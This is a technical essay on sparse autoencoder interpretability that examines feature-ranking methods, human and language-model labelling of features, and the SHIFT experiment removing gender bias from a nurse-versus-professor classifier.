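Many researchers skip the gradient and rank features by how closely their activity follows the label or the output, using, for example, a correlation, a difference between class averages, or a sparse regression. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) proves that such scores cannot in general determine what an intervention will do.

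The gender-only and profession-only probes are a simple case. Any score computed from the ambiguous set is the same for both, but setting the gender signal to zero affects only the gender-only probe. The general proof builds a similar pair by adding a term to the model's response. This term is zero on all the observed activations but has a nonzero slope in some direction along which they never vary. Knowing the model's gradient removes the ambiguity.

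Guo and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice on four language models (GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B), each with a dictionary at one layer, and eleven tasks such as naming a country's language. For each selected feature, they fitted a linear regression of the model's output on the activation along that feature's direction, then compared its slope with the gradient. The median effect according to the gradient was only 2.8–4.6% as large as the regression implied. When they shifted the activations slightly, the outputs changed almost exactly as the gradient predicted.

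The gradient also predicted the direction of change correctly in 91–97% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect, compared with 17–35% for the regression. The regression scored below chance partly because it used only the last token. Many features were active only on earlier tokens, so the regression predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as a wrong answer. The biography probe averages over all tokens, so it would not miss features for this reason. When a further analysis averaged over positions, the regression missed far fewer features but still overestimated their effects.

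Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature ranked first by a correlation-type importance score barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

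Across all the tested combinations of model and task, sets of up to ten features with the largest estimated effects changed the output on new prompts more than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression slopes. But for Gemma-2-2B, sets chosen by the importance score from the Turkish example did better on average. None of the tasks involved a classifier with a spurious signal, but the theoretical point applies even more strongly to such a classifier, because the data in an ambiguous set never vary in the direction that matters. A developer can use correlation to shorten a list of candidates, but should rank them by estimated effect.

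Another shortcut is to find the feature whose direction is closest to a concept's known direction. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026), Bal tested whether features found this way are active when the concept is present. Bal used a toy network that represents 22 known concepts well in 8 dimensions, along with one well-trained autoencoder and one deliberately poor one. A match counted as good if the absolute cosine between the two directions was at least 0.90.

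The abstract reports that up to 77% of the features that passed this bar in the poor autoencoder were never active when their concept was present. That figure is misleading because it comes from 17 of all 22 matched pairs, and most of the 22 did not pass the bar. In a more carefully controlled repeat, this was true of 3 of 18 good matches in the poor autoencoder and 2 of 22 in the well-trained one. These are small numbers from one training run.

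The failures occurred when the toy network stored two concepts in opposite directions along one line and the autoencoder covered both with a single feature. Since a feature's strength cannot be negative, the feature was active for one concept and inactive for the other, even though the cosine for the second concept had an absolute value between 0.986 and 0.9998. In the linear-head formula, f̄_i was zero on the second concept's inputs, so the effect was zero regardless of the feature's alignment with w. Forcing the feature's strength to a negative value did change the output for that concept, so successful steering doesn't show that ablation will work.

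Bal also audited a published dictionary for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of the matched features was never active for its concept. Seven matches are far too few to estimate how often this happens. One feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so labelling features by their nearest concept would give it an arbitrary name.

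SHIFT avoids both shortcuts because it ranks features by their estimated indirect effect. Checking first whether a feature is active is still useful, since it takes one pass through the encoder and rules out features that ablation cannot affect.

### From scores to a list a person can read

Each estimate so far is for one feature at one token of one biography. Marks and colleagues keep positions separate in the grammar tasks, where a word at a given position always plays the same role. But "she" can appear anywhere in a biography, so for biographies they add up each feature's effects over all the tokens and average the totals over biographies, which gives each feature one number.

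A feature's strength on each input has to be multiplied by the output's slope on that input before the results are averaged. Guo and colleagues give an example with two inputs. The feature has strength 0 on the first and 2 on the second, and the output's slope is 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Removing the feature changes the output by an estimated 0 and −2, or −1 on average. Averaging the strengths and slopes first would give −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. This error can be large for features that are rarely active.

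Finally, Marks and colleagues kept the features whose average effect, positive or negative, exceeded a threshold in size. For the biography classifier, they set the threshold at 0.1, which left 67 features. If a feature's true average effect is 0.1, removing it lowers the probability of the correct label by about 10%, on a geometric average.

The threshold is chosen partly to limit how much someone has to read. For one of the grammar tasks, in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, they also chose 0.1 to keep the list manageable, which left 86 entries. When they set everything outside the list to its average, the model kept only 21% of its performance. So a short list can omit most of what the model needs, even if every entry on it is important.

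Averaging can also push a feature below the threshold. If a feature has an effect of 2 on one biography in a hundred and none on the rest, its average is 0.02. A feature that helps the classifier on nurses and hurts it by the same amount on professors averages zero. A developer who worries about rare shortcuts could keep a second list, ranked by each feature's largest effect on any single biography.

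Many weak features can matter together even if none of them reaches the list. Suppose a female nurse's biography has a score of 2, and a hundred features that respond to minor signs of gender contribute 0.03 each. Removing any one of them has an effect of about 0.004, but removing them all lowers the score to −1, and the classifier labels the biography as a professor's. Feature splitting makes this more likely in a large dictionary, where one concept may be spread over many features.

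Strong features can also be missed if they duplicate one another. Suppose the score is 10, and a pronoun feature and a first-name feature contribute 5 each. Removing either one leaves the classifier almost certain, an effect of only 0.007, but removing both lowers the probability to 50%, an effect of 0.69. Estimates made one feature at a time cannot detect such combinations, and as Zhang and Wang point out, the number of pairs to check grows with the square of the number of components. For features in the probe's own layer, ranking by the change in score solves this problem, because removing either feature lowers the score by its full contribution of 5.

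Marks and colleagues check whether their list of components for the grammar tasks is missing any by ablating the listed ones and measuring the remaining performance. Ablating a few features eliminated performance, whereas it took hundreds of neurons to do the same. For a classifier trained on an ambiguous dataset, a loss of accuracy would not show which signal the ablation had removed. But a reader who finds gender features on the list can ablate them, then swap the pronouns and first names in some biographies. If the swap still changes the classifier's output, features below the threshold or the reconstruction error must still carry gender information to the classifier.

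## Judging what a feature means and whether it belongs to the task

The ranking leaves 67 features, each identified only by a number in one of the dictionaries. Before ablating any of them, a person has to work out what each feature detects and decide whether the classifier should use it.

### What the judge sees

Marks and colleagues interpreted each feature using a page like the one their volunteer raters saw. The page shows the tokens that activate the feature most strongly, the tokens whose probability changes most when the feature is ablated, and passages from The Pile. Darker blue in the passages marks stronger activation, so a reader can see whether the feature responds to a single word or a whole passage.

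One of the 67 features, from the attention dictionary of the model's fourth layer, is active on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes words such as "husband" and "née". Marks and colleagues concluded that it probably contributes to the classifier's use of gender, so they ablated it. They kept another feature, from the residual stream after the third layer, that is active on nursing terms such as "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). They judged 55 features irrelevant and kept the other 12. Many of the 67 detect gendered pronouns or names. Only a few concern professions, including one that responds to passages about science and academia.

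The list of changed tokens shows how the feature affects the next word that Pythia-70M predicts, not how it affects the classifier. The classifier applies its own weights to the activations, so a feature that promotes "husband" could push it towards "nurse", towards "professor", or hardly at all. The indirect effect measures the feature's influence on the classifier.

The list is most useful when the passages have no obvious theme. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in the language model Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The passages that activate it share no simple pattern, so someone who looked only at them might dismiss the feature as noise.

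### What it detects and whether it is relevant

The judge decides what each feature detects and whether that is relevant to the task. If the judge decides that a feature detects female pronouns, testing the feature on new text can show that this is wrong. Measuring the model can't settle whether female pronouns are relevant, because that is a question about the task.

Only the classifier's purpose can determine which features to remove. In the ambiguous set, the labels for "nurse or professor" are identical to the labels for "woman or man", so a developer who wanted a gender classifier could train the same probe on the same biographies and get the same 67 features. That developer should keep the feature for female-related words and ablate the one for nursing terms.

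Sometimes the classifier's purpose is unclear. In the chest X-ray data, pneumonia rates differed between emergency-department and inpatient images. A hospital that wants the best overall estimate of a patient's risk might accept a feature that detects the department, because the department is real evidence about the patient. A doctor who wants an independent reading of the lungs should reject it, because she already knows the department and would count the same evidence twice if the classifier used it too.

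### Crowdworkers who switched features off

Before sparse autoencoders became common, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, asked crowdworkers to switch off features in small text classifiers. Each classifier was a convolutional network, which slid 30 filters over a text and recorded how strongly each filter responded to short phrases. Each filter served as one feature, and a final layer combined the filters' strongest responses into a prediction.

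For each feature, ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw a word cloud of phrases from the training data, with larger type for phrases that activated the feature more strongly. Each worker chose the class to which the cloud was relevant, or answered that it could be either. If the majority did not choose the class that the feature supported in the classifier, the researchers disabled the feature. They then retrained the final layer on the original data.

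A first experiment tested whether people could judge features from word clouds. Workers rated the features of a classifier for restaurant reviews, and Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues divided the features by rating into three groups of ten. Disabling the top-rated group lowered the classifier's macro F1 from 0.732 to 0.676, while disabling the lowest-rated group raised it slightly, to 0.743. (F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages it over the classes.) With a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, the ratings were much less informative, and disabling the middle group did more damage than disabling the top one. The researchers suspected that their word clouds did not describe that network's features accurately, which would mean that the quality of a judgement depends partly on how the features are displayed.

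The second experiment concerned gender bias. One classifier sorted biographies from the Bias in Bios data into surgeons and nurses, and another sorted online posts into abusive and harmless. Classifiers trained on the abuse dataset often treat harmless texts about women as abusive. Workers had instructions not to use gender-related terms as evidence for either class.

The researchers measured bias by comparing error rates. To get the false-positive gap, they took the absolute difference between the overall false-positive rate and the rate for texts mentioning men, did the same for texts mentioning women, and added the two differences. For example, if a classifier wrongly calls 10% of all harmless posts abusive, but 4% of those mentioning men and 18% of those mentioning women, the gap is 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14. The false-negative gap is calculated the same way from the rates of missed cases.

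| Classifier | Features disabled, of 30 | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse, original | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| After the workers' vote | 11.3 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| After the stricter rule | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive or harmless, original | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| After the workers' vote | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
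| After the stricter rule | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

All figures are averages over three classifiers. On the biographies, the workers' vote removed more than half of the false-negative gap with little loss of performance. But it kept features whose word clouds contained phrases such as "she supervises nursing students", because most workers connected them with nursing. The workers answered correctly, since they were asked only which class the phrases suggested. They had no way to answer that a cloud was about both nursing and women.

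The researchers then had one annotator disable every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gendered word, even if the phrases also described the occupation. Under this stricter rule, the annotator disabled hardly any more biography features than the vote had, but disabled different ones, and both gaps fell further.

On the abuse data, the vote made the bias worse. The false-positive gap rose from 0.232 to 0.303, an increase larger than the variation between runs, while the false-negative gap barely changed. Many of the features that the vote kept combined abuse with gender, as in "these girls are terrible". Keeping them explains why bias remained, but not why it grew. The retrained final layer may have relied more on them after other features were removed. The stricter rule brought both gaps below their original values, but only by about as much as the results varied between runs, and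 macro F1 fell by 0.04.

### The trouble with a mixed feature

Suppose a feature responds to "she" and to "nursing" with strength 1 each. The classifier's score is the feature's strength minus 1, and a positive score means "nurse".

| Phrase | Strength | Score if kept | Score if set to zero | Score if set to its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She supervises nursing students | 2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
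| He supervises nursing students | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| She supervises physics students | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| He supervises physics students | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

If the judge keeps the feature, the classifier recognises the female nurse but cannot decide about the male one, although the two phrases describe the same job. If the feature is set to zero, the classifier labels everyone a professor, and if it is set to its average, the classifier cannot decide any case. Retraining could correct the constant, but it could not recover the information in the word "nursing" unless another feature also carries it.

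The stricter rule worked well on the biographies probably because they mention the occupation in many ways, so the classifier could still use other features. With abuse directed at women, fewer useful features may remain once every feature with a gendered word is removed. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues recognised that a feature with both useful and harmful patterns is hard to disable, and suggested combining their method with representations that separate concepts better. Sparse autoencoders try to produce such representations.

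In the final experiment, workers rejected one feature even though it was predictive. A classifier for clothing reviews had learned that phrases like "my 3 year old" often appear in positive reviews, as in "my 3 year old son loves this". Disabling six features, including this one, lowered macro F1 on clothing reviews from 0.862 to 0.856 but improved the average over three other kinds of review. Whether the feature belongs to the task depends on whether the developer also cares about other kinds of review.

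### Labels that fit the examples but not the feature

One known source of error in deciding what a feature detects is looking only at its strongest activations, which is how Marks and colleagues chose the passages for the biography features. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest examples were concise and specific but missed many of the weaker ones. Sampling from the whole range of activations produced labels that covered more cases, though some were too broad to mean much.

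Weak activations can matter a lot to a classifier that averages over tokens. Suppose a feature has strength 10 on one token of a 100-token biography and 0.5 on 60 others. The weak activations add up to 30 of the total strength of 40, so if the feature is in the probe's own layer, they supply three quarters of its effect on the score. If the strong token is "née" and the weak ones are ordinary medical vocabulary, a judge who saw only the strongest examples would remove the feature to get rid of gender information, but would mostly remove medical information.

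People also tend to describe a passage's topic and overlook its grammar, as the volunteers who rated Pythia-70M's features often did. Language models can make similar mistakes. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has separate categories for labels that omit a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending, and labels that omit the context, such as the topic or tone. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs the language model that filters labels not to reward a label that describes only the topic of the whole sentence. For the biography classifier, this error could reverse a decision, because a feature for "she" looks like a nursing feature if every passage on the page is about a nurse and the judge attends only to the topic.

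A label can also fit every example shown and still fail to predict which new texts will activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature whose published label was third-person singular verbs. New texts written to match that label did not activate the feature, which actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the label was true of the examples but far too general. Another label, for instructions on web development, failed the same test, and that feature turned out to concern the programming language Dart.

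Testing labels on unseen text takes little work for a list of only 67 features, because the judge can write the texts herself. For a suspected pronoun feature, she might write one text about a female engineer and another about nursing that doesn't mention anyone's gender. If the feature is active on both, it is mixed, and neither "gender" nor "profession" alone would be an accurate label.

### Language models that write and score the labels

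Nobody can check hundreds of thousands of features this way, so researchers use language models to label whole dictionaries. Paulo and colleagues ran a model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed Llama 3.1 70B, another language model, 40 passages of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked, and asked for a short description. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the typical length of such a label as 10–20 tokens.

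A language model then tests the label by using it to predict the feature's activity on other passages. Three tests are common:

- In simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation with the true strengths.
- In detection, it reads a whole passage and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in it.
- In fuzzing, it sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label.

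Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama would cost $18,700 by token-by-token simulation, $676 by fuzzing and $588 by detection. They also had people rate 81 labels against passages. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so the cheaper tests agreed with people about as well as simulation did, or better.

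One feature in their examples has the label "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence". It scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing, so someone looking for gender features would have found it without reading any passages. Another feature's label covers nouns for people, places, ideas and concepts, and it scored only 0.68 and 0.56. Such a label is of little use to a judge, but the low scores at least give her a reason to read the passages herself.

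Typical scores lie between these. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. Average precision was 0.85 and average recall 0.64, so predictions from the labels that a feature would be active were usually right, but they missed more than a third of the cases where it was active. The paper attributes the low recall to labels written from the strongest activations, a problem that also affects human readers.

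High scores can also come from the way the test is built. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their labels and examples. Nearly all the passages in which a feature was active had been cut so that the token with the strongest activation was in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and output "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the labels. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on active and inactive examples, so guessing gives 0.5.

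The exact score of Chen's rule is uncertain because Neuronpedia did not store which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the program's code. If the marks on inactive examples were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880. The result also doesn't prove that the language models exploited the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the 16 examples per model where it gave the wrong answer. But a good score on these tests is weak evidence for a label when a rule that ignores the label does better. Chen also cites earlier work in which dictionaries trained on networks with random weights scored well on such metrics.

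A stronger control is to shuffle the labels among features. On passages cut at random positions, one commercial scorer's predictions correlated with the true strengths at 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The labels therefore contained information about the 49 features tested, though not enough to predict their strengths closely.

The choice of inactive passages also matters. If they are random web text, a label such as "text about women" easily separates them from the active passages, even if the feature detects only women in medicine. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder test that adds inactive passages on which a feature with a similar direction is active. The test also samples active passages from all four quartiles of activation strength, and two different language models test each other's labels.

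Kim and colleagues add human review. Their system shows a person the labels from three language models beside the scores from three tests, and treats agreement as a sign of reliability. Because models can also agree when they share a bias, the person compares the labels with the passages too. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then judges the remaining features in a dictionary of 16,384.

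All these scores concern what a feature detects. Even a perfect label, such as "female pronouns", doesn't settle whether the classifier should use that feature. Some later benchmarks have a language model decide this too.

### Does general text give the answer away?

The passages Marks and colleagues read came from The Pile, which includes text about male nurses, female professors and women in every other occupation. In an online discussion of SHIFT in 2024, one commenter objected that the method is supposed to work without examples that break the link between gender and profession. People label features by noticing which texts activate them, and the commenter argued that if those texts include such examples, the labels probably work mostly because of them. SHIFT would then be closer to methods that use unlabelled examples on which a good and a bad classifier give different answers.

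Samuel Marks disagreed. He strongly expected that he and his colleagues could have interpreted the features about as well from the ambiguous biographies alone, because some features are active only on female pronouns and a reader would notice that. He conceded that the biographies could not rule out a feature that is active on female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but he considered this far-fetched. He added that ruling out such alternatives might be a more serious problem with larger models and subtler behaviour.

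His reply is plausible for simple features because gender and profession coincide across biographies but appear in different tokens. In "She is an RN in Ohio", "She" indicates gender and "RN" indicates the profession. A reader who sees which word is shaded can tell which of the two the feature responds to, without ever seeing a male nurse. FIND offers some support, since its word clouds came only from the training data and still revealed which features contained gendered phrases. However, those biographies included male nurses and female surgeons, so FIND does not test the fully ambiguous case.

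The reply is weaker for features that respond to context. A later layer can combine "she" with the medical words before it, and only a text about a woman in another profession would show whether the feature depends on both. People also tend to label features by topic, which would make this dependence harder to notice, since every biography of a woman in the ambiguous set is also about nursing.

It also leaves out how the dictionary was trained. Training on The Pile helps keep gender and nursing in separate features, regardless of which passages the judge reads later.

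Marks and colleagues acknowledge that they use additional unlabelled text, but say they use no additional labels and no further unlabelled biographies from the classification dataset. Needing this extra text is no reason for a developer who has access to general text to avoid the method. It matters more where no such text is available, or where the text contains the same coincidence as the training data. A direct test could give two groups of judges the same 67 features, show one group passages from The Pile and the other only the ambiguous biographies, and compare which features each group chose to remove.

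## The SHIFT experiment on nurses and professors

Marks and colleagues examined the 67 features on the list and chose 55 to remove and 12 to keep. They then tested whether removing the 55 would turn a classifier that mostly recognises gender into one that recognises profession.

### From the biased probe to the edited one

The experiment starts with the biased probe, a logistic regression that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M's averaged activations in one pass through the ambiguous set. They compared probes from different layers on held-out biographies from the same set, and the fifth of the model's six layers performed best. A developer without balanced data could choose a layer the same way.

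To apply SHIFT, the researchers set the 55 features to zero on every token while the model ran, and left the probe's weights unchanged. The features came from dictionaries at several depths, so zeroing one near the input also changed what later layers computed. In an optional last step, they retrained the probe on the ambiguous set with the same labels, but with activations from the model with those features zeroed. Pythia-70M's weights stayed the same throughout.

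Each version of the classifier gets two scores on the balanced set. Profession accuracy is the share of people whose profession it gets right. Gender accuracy checks the same outputs against gender, counting "nurse" as correct for every woman and "professor" for every man. A classifier that ignores gender gets 50% on this measure, so the target is 50%, not zero.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group | Male professors and female nurses | Male nurses and female professors |
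|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

Marks and colleagues report the first three columns of figures, and the last two follow from them by arithmetic. Let s be the average profession accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and u the average on male nurses and female professors. When the classifier gets a male nurse's profession right, that output counts as wrong about his gender. With four groups of equal size,

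profession accuracy = (s + u)/2

gender accuracy = (s + 100 − u)/2

The sum of the two accuracies is therefore s + 50, and the difference is u − 50.

The original probe was trained only on male professors and female nurses. It classified these groups almost perfectly but got about three quarters of male nurses and female professors wrong. Ablation raised accuracy on male nurses and female professors by 60 points and lowered it on the groups seen in training by about 7. Retraining then improved accuracy on both sets of groups. The larger gain, 6.6 points, was on male nurses and female professors, although the training data still contained neither.

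On their project page, Marks and colleagues say the result matches the performance of training on balanced data. That is true of average profession accuracy, but accuracy on the worst group is still 2.9 points lower. The retrained classifier is also still 4 points more accurate on people who fit the stereotype than on people who don't, a gap that the classifier trained on balanced data does not show. These differences are small, and the published figures have no error bars. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, repeated the ablation and got 59% for the original probe instead of 61.9%, so a gap of two or three points may just reflect how the probe was trained.

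### Why retraining on the same labels can help

Retraining the probe on the same biographies and labels that made it biased can improve it, partly by adjusting its offset, the constant it adds to every score. Setting a feature to zero removes the feature's average contribution as well as its variation, which can push everyone's score towards one profession. Adjusting the offset can correct this.

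The accuracies fit this explanation. Reliance on gender alone would tend to lower accuracy about equally for male nurses and female professors, whereas a shifted offset lowers it for one group and raises it for the other. After ablation, one of these groups was at 76.0%, so the other must have been at about 93%. After retraining, the two groups were at 89.0% and about 93%.

The labels also fit gender and profession equally well, so how much the probe relies on each depends on how strongly the activations encode it. Ablation changes those strengths. In the toy case from the first section, the activations encode gender and profession as the pair (k·g, p), and training gives the probe weights proportional to (k, 1). Suppose ablation changes the pair to (r·g, q·p). With the old weights, the score is proportional to k·r·g + q·p, so gender counts k·r/q times as much as profession. Retraining makes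 the weights proportional to (r, q). The score is then proportional to r²·g + q²·p, so gender counts (r/q)² times as much as profession.

The classifier gets male nurses right only if this ratio is below 1:

| What the judge removed | k | r | q | Ratio with old weights | Ratio after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the gender signal | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Too little of the gender signal | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
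| Mostly the profession signal, by mistake | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

When the judge has removed most of the gender signal, the old probe gives no clear classification for male nurses, while the retrained probe classifies them correctly. If too much of the gender signal remains, retraining helps a little, but not enough to classify them correctly. In general, retraining lowers the ratio whenever r/q is smaller than k, meaning that ablation weakened the gender signal proportionally more than the profession signal.

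If the judge mostly removed the profession signal, retraining can make the probe rely on gender, because gender is now the stronger signal in the activations. The probe in the last row relied mainly on profession at the start and still classified male nurses correctly after the mistaken ablation, but retraining made it rely on gender. Accuracy on the ambiguous set would be perfect in every case, so a developer could not use it to detect the problem.

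A retrained probe can also pick up gender from features that nobody reviewed. If the original probe gave a gender feature almost no weight, that feature would have almost no indirect effect and would not be among the 67 listed. A probe trained without the pronoun features might start using it, or might use gender information left in the reconstruction errors. A sensible precaution is to estimate the effects again for the retrained probe and read any features that are new to the list. Marks and colleagues also limited the risk by retraining only the probe, since a retrained language model could have learned new ways to use "she" to predict the answer.

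For Pythia-70M, there is no sign that gender came back. Gender accuracy fell from 54.0% to 52.0% with retraining.

### What the comparisons control for

A rise in accuracy after ablation does not by itself show that sparse autoencoder features or human judgement were necessary. Marks and colleagues ran four comparisons on the same probe:

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
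|---|---|---|---|
| Random features ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing. This shows that the editing procedure doesn't improve the classifier no matter what it removes, but it rules out little else. Only about one feature in 340 is active on an average token, so a random 55 would usually include no active ones. A harder test would have ablated 55 features chosen at random from the 67 on the list, all of which were known to affect the classifier.

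The concept bottleneck probe tests whether a developer could get the same benefit by naming the intended concept in words. Marks and colleagues chose 20 keywords, ten for nursing (such as "hospital" and "triage") and ten for academic life (such as "tenure" and "dissertation"). They computed a vector for each keyword by taking the model's activation on it and subtracting the average over all 20. They then trained a probe on the ambiguous labels, using the 20 cosines between each biography's average activation and the keyword vectors as inputs.

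This method doesn't require a dictionary or a suspicion that the probe uses gender, and it closed about two thirds of the gap in profession accuracy between the original probe and the one trained on balanced data. Gender can still leak in through the keywords. If the model associates "nurse" with women, a woman's biography will be closer to that keyword than the biography of a man with the same job, and using that difference helps the probe fit the ambiguous labels.

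Marks and colleagues also tested whether the editing could have worked without a sparse autoencoder, by editing neurons instead. They could not run SHIFT itself on neurons because they could interpret hardly any of them. For example, one neuron seemed to be active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, but more strongly on every token of a sentence containing capital letters or numbers, and they could not tell whether it had more to do with gender or with profession. They instead used the balanced set to find the 55 neurons with the largest effect on predicting gender, and set each to its average value. This did much worse than SHIFT, even though it used labels that SHIFT does not use.

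"Sparse Feature Circuits" explains the neuron result by saying that the neurons most involved in predicting gender also help to predict profession. That may be right, but 55 neurons may also be too few. By the same arithmetic as before, the edited classifier was right about 98.7% of male professors and female nurses but only 52.3% of male nurses and female professors, so it was still using gender heavily. On the grammar tasks, many more neurons than features were needed to account for the same share of the model's performance, so removing equal numbers of each probably removes unequal shares of the signal. The result is evidence that editing this classifier takes fewer features than neurons, but it does not show that removing more neurons would fail.

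For the last comparison, Marks and colleagues replaced the human judge with gender labels. They ranked the 67 features by their effect on gender predictions in the balanced set and ablated the top 55. Profession accuracy was again 88.5%, so they concluded that choosing features by human judgment worked about as well as using the labels.

The experiment is a weaker test of human judgement than it looks. Any two choices of 55 features from 67 must share at least 43, so even a careless judge who picked 55 would have removed most of the same ones. The worst-group figure of 62.9% also seems to be wrong. The other two accuracies imply an average of 84.2% on male nurses and female professors, so even if one group were at 100%, the other could not be below 68.4%. The figure may come from a different sample or be a misprint. Either way, it isn't good evidence that the human choice protected the worst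 group better than the labels did. Ablating all 67 features would have shown how much the decision to keep 12 of them mattered.

### The same experiment on Gemma-2-2B

The version of the paper published at ICLR 2025 adds a run on Gemma-2-2B, a language model roughly 30 times the size of Pythia-70M. Marks and colleagues used existing dictionaries, with 16,384 features each, from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders. They left out its embedding dictionaries because those are small and experimental.

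The researchers judged 43 of the 46 features on this classifier's list irrelevant and kept the other three. They neither judged nor ablated a separate group of features, active mainly on the marker that opens every text, because nobody could tell what those features meant. Such features can still have large effects on the model's output.

| Method on Gemma-2-2B | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
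|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random features ablated | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| Features chosen with gender labels | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

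On Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT with retraining matches training on balanced data even more closely than it did on Pythia-70M. Retraining also accounted for more of the total gain in profession accuracy, since ablation alone supplied only about 30% of it, compared with about 85% on Pythia-70M.

Ablation stopped the Gemma classifier from following gender, since gender accuracy fell to 51.5%. The poor profession accuracy probably reflects a shifted offset. The figures imply that the classifier was right about 50% of one of the two groups that break the stereotype and about 99% of the other, as expected if it had started giving one profession's label too often to both men and women. The large recovery after retraining also fits this explanation. A developer who ablates most of the features on a list should therefore treat retraining as an important step, and might also try setting features to their averages,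 which would disturb the offset less.

The concept bottleneck probe was a much stronger baseline here. SHIFT with retraining had higher profession accuracy than the probe, by 9.8 points on Pythia-70M and 4.8 on Gemma-2-2B. If a developer can already describe the intended concept in 20 keywords, that is a small gain for the work of finding, reading and judging features. Two models are too few to show whether the gap narrows as models grow.

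Marks and colleagues also chose an especially biased Gemma classifier. Many layers did equally well on the ambiguous set, so they used the balanced set to pick the layer whose probe generalised worst, explaining that they wanted as much room for improvement as possible. A developer might have ended up with a less biased classifier. Karvonen and colleagues, who trained their probes with different settings, found that probes on Gemma-2-2B mostly picked up profession. Their nurse-and-professor probe had 86% profession accuracy and 64% gender accuracy before any editing, and training with large batches could bring gender accuracy below 55%. The Gemma run is good evidence that SHIFT can repair a badly biased classifier on a larger model, but little evidence of how often such classifiers arise.

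### Solving the task one word at a time

In 2025, critics of the experiment argued online that the task is too simple to show what sparse autoencoders add. The strongest cues to gender in a biography are single words such as "she" and "his", and nursing and academia also have distinctive vocabularies. A method that only recognises particular words might therefore do well.

Ten of the 55 ablated features belong to the embedding dictionary. The embedding of "she" is the same in every sentence, so a feature at that point can respond only to which token is present, never to the context. The critics ablated these ten alone, and then the other 45 alone. Karvonen and colleagues, two of whom had worked on SHIFT, had published a similar breakdown the year before:

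| Features ablated | Profession accuracy, critics | Worst group, critics | Profession accuracy, Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and later layers | 88.5% | 76.0% | 88% |
| Embedding only | 85.6% | 72.3% | 86% |
| Later layers only | About 84% | 58.5% | 84% |

The top row in the critics' columns repeats the original SHIFT result. Starting from 61.9%, removing only the ten embedding features achieves 89% of the gain from removing all 55, and removing only the other 45 achieves about 83%. These shares add up to far more than 100%, so the effects of the two sets must largely overlap. That would make sense if many of the later features carry information from the embedding about words like "she", because removing that information at either point would have much the same effect.

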